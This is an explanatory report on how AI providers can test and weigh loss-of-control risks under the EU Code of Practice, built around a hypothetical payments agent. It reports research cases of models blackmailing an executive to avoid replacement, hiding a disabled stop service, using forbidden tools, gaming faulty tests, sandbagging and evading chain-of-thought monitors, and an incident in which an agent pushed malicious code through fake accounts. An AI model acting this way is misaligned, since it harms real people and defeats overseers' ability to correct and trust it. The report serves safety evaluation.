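Question-and-answer sets reveal little about these tendencies, so researchers put models in situations where they have to act. In a well-known 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

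The researchers also changed parts of the story, such as the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. This let them see which pressures led to the blackmail. The Code gives varying individual parts of an evaluation as one example of how to show internal validity.

A staged dilemma can show that a model will do something in at least one situation, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model would do so in ordinary use, where few emails contain both a threat to the model and the means to prevent it. The scenario may also leave the model few attractive alternatives, in which case the result is partly due to how the scenario was designed.

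In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, an agent might report that an overnight job now runs faster without mentioning that it disabled the stop service. The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to follow written principles against such behaviour, and tested them before and after. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear.

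This before-and-after design is useful under Appendix 3.3 because it measures the effect of a particular mitigation. It works only if the later test is as hard for the model to distinguish from real use as the earlier one, since a model that detects a test may behave better only during the test.

### Tendencies under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models' choices change as pressure increases. It argues that testing capabilities alone is not enough, because a model may hide its abilities or gain new ones quickly. It therefore gave each model simulated tools for dangerous acts that the model might not be able to carry out unaided.

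The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (which includes self-copying, acquiring resources and resisting interference). In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools, either of which should complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would cause.

1. The agent gathers the information it needs and tries to complete the task.
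2. Whenever it uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message and learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system.
3. If it does not turn to the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages that apply increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline, larger financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. The senders also become more senior.
4. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has gone through every level of pressure.

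A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. The table shows five of the 12 models tested. In the last column, the forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name, but its function and the warnings about it are the same.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
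| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool almost equally often, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used it about six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. A provider that tested the models only without pressure would have missed this difference. The models could also recognize the rule they were breaking, since they answered no in more than 99% of cases when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools.

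The effect of the tool's name suggests that some models responded more to alarming words than to the consequences described in their instructions. This matters for the payments agent because real administrative tools usually have dull names. Results also varied by subject. In self-proliferation, the category closest to loss of control, o3 used the forbidden tool in 8.8% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 90.5%.

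These percentages don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in normal work, because the safe tool never succeeds, even before the pressure starts, and an agent can finish its task only by breaking the rule. An agent that gives up receives the next message. A run can last 156 turns, and one use of the forbidden tool at any point counts as a failure. The researchers also used some of the tested models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write and check the scenarios, which could have affected those models' results. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is more useful to a provider today than the scores are.

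### Groups of agents

A model may also behave differently when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

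In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found in a further experiment that the gap came from a single sentence that only the teams had received, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents worked alone but received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it.

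Agents cheated far more often when they could see an example of cheating. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

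Not every model followed the crowd. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Under the Code, this behaviour is most clearly misalignment with human intent, because the agents broke an explicit instruction. It fits "colluding" less well, because the agents copied one another without any sign of a joint plan. Part of the effect may not be a propensity, because a teammate's cheat shows the agent how to cheat, though it could also act as permission. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one, but most still copied the rejected one. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no indication of who wrote it, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

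The study covers one kind of task, and most of its experiments used a single OpenAI model. Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The cheating habit also did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

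Even so, a provider that tested this model alone would have reported a 7% rate for a behaviour that reached 94% in some teams. The payments agent works with a reviewing agent, and other copies of it may read its past changes. Appendix 3.2 requires tests to match the expected use, so the provider should test the agents together and let them see each other's work.

### Measuring a tendency on a scale

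The tests above count harmful acts, but for some tendencies, too little can be as much of a problem as too much. A payments agent with no appetite for risk might never release payment for a necessary repair, whereas a reckless one might release it without checking. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure such tendencies. It gives each task an "ideal band", and success is likely when the strength of the tendency falls within that band. In conventional models of test performance, by contrast, more ability always improves the chance of success.

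To try it out, they pushed six families of models to show more or less of a tendency and estimated how far each had shifted. Propensities and capabilities together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. This supports the Code's decision to consider the two together.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the Code as one reason to study propensities and extends the method to 28 of them. Each propensity has a scale from −3 to +3 and a set of multiple-choice questions, 8,376 in total. The list comes mainly from psychology and includes risk aversion, conformity and the need for power. The last of these is close to the Code's "power-seeking", but the battery has no scale for resistance to goal modification or for collusion.

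The researchers have not yet used the battery to measure a model. One AI model wrote the questions and gave each an intended band, and a second model estimated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one point at both ends for 83.2%. A provider could use the questions for a quick profile of a model, but would still have to show that an agent's multiple-choice answers predict what it does with administrator credentials.

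### How many clean runs are enough

If the provider runs the payments agent 1,000 times in realistic conditions and sees no harmful act, the true rate may still be above zero. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a harmful act, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*.

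A thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3% per run. The payments company makes 10 million runs a year, so the result is compatible with as many as 30,000 harmful acts a year. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the provider can't tell from this test alone.

| Runs without a harmful act | 95% upper bound per run | Harmful acts this allows in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
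| 100 | about 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | 10 |

Evaluators would need to complete about 74 runs a minute, day and night, to finish 3 million in the Code's example period of 20 business days. That is roughly four times the rate at which the company uses the agent. A large provider could probably manage this by running many copies at once, but people could not read that many results, so the provider would have to rely on software to spot harmful acts. If the software caught only half of them, the upper bound would double.

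Repeating the same few scenarios also weakens the evidence. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 100 times each, and that the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario. The provider has then tested only ten situations. Even if it drew them at random from the agent's normal work, up to 26% of situations could still trigger the harmful act. In that case, adding new scenarios would lower this upper bound much faster than repeating the old ones.

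## What a test shows when the model can recognise it

A thousand clean test runs show that the payments agent's rate of harmful acts is below about 0.3%, but only if the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. An agent that leaves the stop service alone will pass, and the results will look identical whether it does so because it respects the control or because it has recognised the test.

Researchers call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and it can distort a result in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, so evaluators underestimate the risk. It may also behave worse than usual if it believes its surroundings are simulated and expects no real consequences, in which case evaluators may overestimate the risk. In a capability test, a model can also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag",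 for example by failing hacking tasks it could solve.

### What the Code says about it

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations", and gives sandbagging as its example. The duty probably covers an agent that acts more carefully during a test than in real use, as well as one that hides its capabilities. The more careful agent doesn't underperform in the ordinary sense, but it systematically gives evaluators a false belief about how it normally acts, and the glossary's definition of deception doesn't require intent to mislead. Because the duty is only to "minimise" the risk, a provider doesn't have to prove that its model can never recognise a test.

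Appendix 1.3.1 counts recognising an evaluation as self-reasoning, so evaluation awareness is itself a possible source of systemic risk, as well as a problem for the people who run the tests.

The glossary gives two relevant examples of how evaluators can show that a result is accurate. They can use written reasoning that is legible and representative of the model's "inner workings", and they can measure or reduce the model's capability to evade oversight. The Code sets no limit on how often a model may recognise a test, and gives no method for discounting a result when it does.

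### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92.

Results since then have depended heavily on the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage. The models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment, which makes this result more convincing. In other simulated tests later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received from its tools were fabricated.

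Models also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. In 0.76% of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic, the model's reasoning suggested that it thought it was in a simulation, although the work was real. A rate this low gives providers little reason to hope that a model will suspect tests everywhere and therefore behave well everywhere. But if the payments agent made the same mistake equally often, it would still treat real payments as simulated in about 76,000 runs a year.

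In their 2025 study of covert actions, Apollo Research and OpenAI altered models' written reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning was altered to include a statement that the situation was a test, and more often when the statement was that it was not a test. Part of the improvement after training may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

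### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a test of models' hacking skills produced the clearest case so far of a model harming the interests of real people while describing them as simulated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the test and described it in its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to complete a challenge, such as finding protected data, inside a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-misuse filters to see the models' full abilities.

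On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and then reviewed them. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then submitted malicious code to a real developer's open-source project, which was unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

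This conduct fits what the Code calls "lawlessness", since the law would forbid a human security tester from doing the same to a stranger's project. The agents also came close to "colluding". One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The design of the test explains part of the behaviour. Faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge look impossible within the rules, and no instruction expressly forbade deceiving people. However, agents also went outside the intended scope in some runs with adequate instructions.

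Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". If it reasonably took them for characters in the exercise, the incident was mainly a factual mistake. A model can make such a mistake through no fault of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

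### Replaying the incident

To find out whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues returned it to the moment just before it submitted the malicious code.

1. They started with the summary of earlier work that a model uses to continue a long task, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.
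3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Software without internet access generated the responses to its actions, so nothing it did reached anyone.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every replay ended in an attempt.

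They then added a section to the summary explicitly forbidding the model to attack, and it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 replays. This worked far better than giving the model the facts. If the payments agent were similar, telling it that the payments are real might achieve less than forbidding it to touch the stop service.

The gap between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Even so, a provider can't replace a behavioural test by asking the model questions.

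The researchers also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on a file of notes for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Mythos 5 took this file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human developers keep such files. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the year, 2026, as evidence of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model that June.

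All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when they reasoned badly. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

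Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It judged the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In XenoSpectrum's account, attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

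### What newer models did

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each scenario gave a model a hacking challenge with a specified target and a record of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
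|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

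Some of the low figures may be unreliable. Opus 4.8's reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs hit a text limit before their planned end, so its rate could be higher in longer runs.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed. Test recognition and better training could both have played a part, and the published rates don't show how much each contributed.

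The same doubt applies to another set of UK AISI tests, on whether models would continue research sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute warned about rising evaluation awareness when it reported these results.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought can help to explain why it did not attack in a test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero in the table, but the reasons in GPT-5.5's chain of thought were mostly practical barriers, while those in Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if an attack were easier. A provider that looked only at the models' actions would treat them as equally safe.

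The chain of thought can also show that a model suspects a test, although it will miss some cases. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of that suspicion, so the true rate of recognition could lie between the two figures.

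A lack of worrying reasoning is weak evidence of safety. Among replays in which the model continued the attack, the share containing any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. A reader looking for such reasoning would have missed the rest. Invalid reasoning can also make a harmful act look acceptable. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its monitor for reviewing records after the event would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents.

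Chains of thought may also become less informative. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Järviniemi and colleagues see motivated reasoning as one way this could happen, because future models may describe harmful actions as benign and useful.

Even a complete chain of thought comes from the model under investigation. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify it, but they found it crucial to understanding the incident. A provider that offers written reasoning as evidence therefore needs some independent sign that the reasoning represents the model's inner workings, which the glossary's example assumes it does.

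### Reading internal activity

Researchers can use interpretability tools to search a model's activations for patterns that appear when it recognises a test, even if it writes nothing about being tested. They can then suppress those patterns and repeat the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more frequent.

For the payments agent, a provider could run the same scenarios with and without the suppression. If the agent disabled the stop service only under suppression, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If its behaviour didn't change, the original result would be more convincing, provided the tool had found the right pattern. Suppression might also disturb other parts of the model's judgement, so the altered agent is an imperfect guide to the one on the market. A provider could therefore reasonably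 use such tools to check a behavioural result, but would struggle to justify relying on them alone.

### What the clean runs are still worth

Suppose the payments agent recognised the test in 900 of its 1,000 clean runs. If those 900 runs are no evidence of how it behaves at work, only 100 runs count. The 95% upper bound then rises from about 0.3% to about 3% per run, so a year of 10 million runs could include up to about 300,000 harmful acts instead of 30,000. The provider would need 10,000 clean runs in total to get back to the original bound at the same rate of recognition.

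The most cautious assumption is that the 900 runs provide no evidence. But recognition may make harmful acts less likely without preventing them entirely. If it multiplies their rate by *k*, each recognised run counts as a fraction *k* of an ordinary run, and the upper bound is about 3/(100 + 900*k*).

| Effect of recognising the test | *k* | 95% upper bound per run | Harmful acts this allows in 10 million runs |
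|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 | about 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Halves the rate of harmful acts | 0.5 | about 0.55% | 55,000 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 0.1 | about 1.6% | 160,000 |
| Prevents harmful acts entirely | 0 | about 3% | 300,000 |

Experiments that raise or suppress awareness can help estimate *k*, but only if the agent misbehaves often enough for evaluators to compare the rates. If it never misbehaves, the provider has to use an estimate from harder scenarios or an earlier model, and should say so.

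The 100 unrecognised runs may also be unrepresentative. The agent may recognise a test precisely when the scenario offers a conspicuous chance to misbehave, such as administrator credentials left in an open file. The unrecognised runs would then be those in which it had little reason to touch the stop service, and even the 3% bound would be too low for situations in which it had a stronger reason. More realistic scenarios, perhaps built from records of the agent's normal work, would help more than thousands of extra runs that the agent can recognise.

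Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If a model recognises that its conduct is being tested and still misbehaves, it has failed in conditions that should have favoured good behaviour. A failure is harder to interpret when the model thinks only that its environment is simulated, not that its conduct is being tested. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet. Even so, its attacks went beyond the task it had been given.

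In July, Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated, but they were real people. For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the payments agent disabled the stop service in a run it believed to be simulated, the provider would have to explain that run before relying on the runs without undesired behaviour.

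## Estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

The provider of the payments agent now has its test results and some idea of how far to trust them. It still has to estimate how likely a two-day payments failure is and determine whether it may release the model. Measures 3.3 to 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cover these steps.

### Modelling the risk

Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art "risk modelling", which the glossary describes as a structured way to specify the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The provider starts from its scenarios and adds what it has learned from research and testing.

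In the payments scenario, a severe failure depends on three things. The agent has to disable the stop service and try to keep its job running, it has to find administrator credentials, and the company has to miss what it did until payments fail. A simple model multiplies them:

*severe events a year = attempts a year × share with the needed access × share that goes undetected*

Each factor needs its own evidence. Propensity tests provide the number of attempts, the company's records of where it keeps credentials provide the share with access, and trials of the monitoring software provide the share that goes undetected. A capability test can rule out the scenario by showing that the agent cannot carry out one of the steps. If the agent can carry out every step, the test provides little evidence of how often it will.

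### Estimating probability and severity

Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm based on its own analysis and any serious incidents. It can choose how to express the estimate, and the Code's examples are a score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact such as "unlikely" and "high", and numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

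Suppose that once in every million runs, the agent disables the stop service and tries to keep its job running, which means 10 attempts a year. It finds the credentials in 20% of those attempts, and 10% of the attempts where it finds them go undetected. The estimate is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 severe events a year, or one every five years. These figures are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

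| Assumption | Attempts a year | With access | Undetected | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misbehaves at random moments | 10 | 20% | 10% | 0.2 |
| The agent acts only when it is likely to go unnoticed | 10 | 20% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Attempts are at the upper bound from 1,000 clean test runs | 30,000 | 20% | 10% | 600 |

A provider might arrive at the 10% figure by planting harmful acts at random and counting how many the monitoring software misses. That is a fair test if the agent misbehaves at random, but the software will miss more of the acts of an agent that acts only when it is likely to go unnoticed. If 80% of that agent's attempts go undetected, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 1.6 events a year. The chance of at least one event in a year rises from about 18% to about 80%, assuming events occur independently and at a steady rate. Such an agent might also make fewer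 attempts, but the estimate would return to 0.2 only if attempts fell to 1.25 a year. The provider therefore needs to know when the agent misbehaves as well as how often.

The figure of 600 cannot be right, because that many two-day failures would not fit in a year. But it shows that a thousand clean runs are not enough to support an assumption of 10 attempts a year. The provider would need other evidence for that assumption, such as a much larger test or records of how an earlier version behaved in actual use.

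All these estimates are for one company. If a hundred similar companies used the agent in the same way, even the lowest estimate would mean 20 severe events a year across the EU. The total could understate the severity, because a flaw in a shared model might cause several companies' payments to fail at once.

Reporting only a "moderate" risk would satisfy the Code's wording on formats, but 0.2 and 1.6 events a year could both fit that description. A verbal score is much more useful if the provider also states the assumptions behind it, especially the one about detection.

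### Why risk tiers start from capabilities

Under Measure 4.1, the provider sets and justifies the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, these are mainly measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. If tiers do not suit a particular risk, the provider can use other criteria, unless it is one of the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of those four, so every signatory needs capability tiers for it.

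The Code doesn't say where the tiers should lie or how much risk is acceptable. A provider might set the following tiers for agents like the one in the payments scenario:

| Tier | Capability (required) | Limit on propensity for release (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told to disable a stop service, the agent fails in every test environment | None |
| 2 | Told to disable a stop service, it succeeds in at least one environment | It does so without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 realistic runs |
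| 3 | It can also start copies of itself on other machines | It does either without permission in fewer than 1 in a million realistic runs |

Without the last column, an agent that disables the stop service once in a million runs would be in the same tier as one that does so once in a hundred.

There are good reasons to start from capabilities. They are easier to establish than propensities, since a single success is enough, and they are harder to change. Someone who steals a model can retrain it to ignore its safety training, and a tier that had been set lower because the model behaved well would then be wrong. Providers can forecast capabilities to some extent, which matters because Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Finally, the AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

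Without the rule, a provider would also benefit from using tests that the model can recognise, because good behaviour in those tests could move the model into a lower tier.

For loss of control, however, the dangerous capabilities are largely the same ones that make an agent useful. A coding agent that couldn't stop processes, handle credentials or work for hours without help would be little use to the payments company. Most advanced agents will therefore fall into the same tier, although their behaviour can differ widely. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, would probably share a tier despite their very different attack rates in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges.

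A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model tries, so the result also depends on a propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. The model was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can do this but not that it tends to. But if a model did this on its own initiative, and the boundary between two tiers lay between the two accuracy scores, the provider would put the model in the wrong tier.

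Capability tiers work well for determining when a provider needs strong evidence of safety, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a capable model is safe enough to release. Measure 4.1 partly makes up for this. A provider can leave propensities out of its tiers, but its decision on acceptability must take into account everything it learned while identifying and analysing the risk, including its results on propensities. The main drawback of leaving propensities out of the tiers is that a provider without a written limit can look at the results before deciding how much misbehaviour is too much.

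### The safety margin

The provider must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about three things:

- **the sources of the risk**, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- **the assessment**, for example because testers did not bring out everything the model can or will do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
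- **the mitigations**, which someone, or the model itself, might circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

Because propensities count as sources of risk, the safety margin should account for uncertainty about them even if the risk tiers are defined only by capabilities. The Code gives no formula for the margin's size.

Suppose the provider of the payments agent decides to accept at most 0.5 severe events a year. Its first estimate, 0.2, is below that limit. But if the agent is selective about when it acts, the true figure is eight times the estimate, or 1.6. To allow for this, the provider would need a first estimate of no more than about 0.06. It could achieve that by working with the payments company to store credentials more securely, so that the agent finds them in about 6% of attempts instead of 20%.

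### Whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue to develop the model, offer it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the rule also covers an agent that works only inside the company that trained it.

If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably will soon stop being acceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, implement mitigations, and then repeat the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on whether the risks are acceptable before it proceeds. The provider makes this decision itself, and the measure does not require it to get the AI Office's approval before a release.

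### Safety mitigations

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to get round the model's safeguards with carefully written prompts (jailbreaking). The Code lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples, most of which would reduce a particular factor in the payments estimate.

The provider can reduce the number of attempts by filtering out training data that might produce undesirable propensities, or by fine-tuning the model to behave differently. It can also release the model in stages, beginning with vetted users, so that there are fewer runs while the provider learns from early use. The share of attempts in which the agent has access depends mostly on the payments company, but the provider can offer the company tools, such as settings that keep the agent away from credentials. Monitoring the model's inputs and outputs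 and using techniques that make its reasoning more transparent can each reduce the share of attempts that goes undetected.

The Code also mentions techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, and defences against a model subverting the other mitigations. Those defences matter most for loss of control, because an agent that can disable a stop service may also be able to disable the software that monitors it. One act would then defeat two safeguards that the provider had counted separately.

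### Models as insider threats

Under Commitment 6, which covers security, the provider sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing. The glossary describes the outsiders as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It defines insider threats to include AI models and systems as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

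Appendix 4.4 therefore requires providers to protect against sabotage by models and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) out of secure storage. The listed measures include running models in isolated computing environments (sandboxes) and checking training data for signs of tampering. Providers can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

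These security duties apply whether or not a test has found a tendency to escape, so they depend less on propensity tests than the decision about acceptability does.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. It is less convincing for sabotage, since a weaker model with access to a provider's internal systems could still damage them.

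### The shortcut for similar models

Providers often release a new version of a model that differs little from the last. Appendix 2 requires less of them if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Providers make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for cyber offence but not for loss of control. Where it qualifies, the provider doesn't need independent external evaluators before release and doesn't have to give such evaluators free access afterwards.

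A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases the provider must know the model well enough and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore be the reference for loss of control even if its provider never tested its propensities to the Code's standard.

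As already described, the new model must meet the condition on known differences and score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks. These can be "light-weight", and the provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The new model also must not raise any materially different risk scenario.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence that two models have the same propensities. Under the condition on scores, a lower score counts as safer. This makes sense for a test of hacking skill but not for a test of honesty, where a lower score usually means a less honest model, so the drafters seem to have had capabilities in mind. A model that deliberately underperformed would also meet the condition more easily than one that performed as well as it could. And the best-known public benchmarks contain almost nothing on power-seeking or resistance to goal modification.

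Suppose a provider retrains the payments agent to finish more jobs without asking for permission. The agent's scores on coding questions might not change, but it could become much more likely to disable the stop service. A provider that wants to use the shortcut for loss of control should run the same behavioural tests on the original and retrained models and compare the rates.

If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to carry out everything it skipped.

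### How firmly companies' frameworks bind them

The Code leaves the criteria to each provider, so its effect depends on what providers write in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

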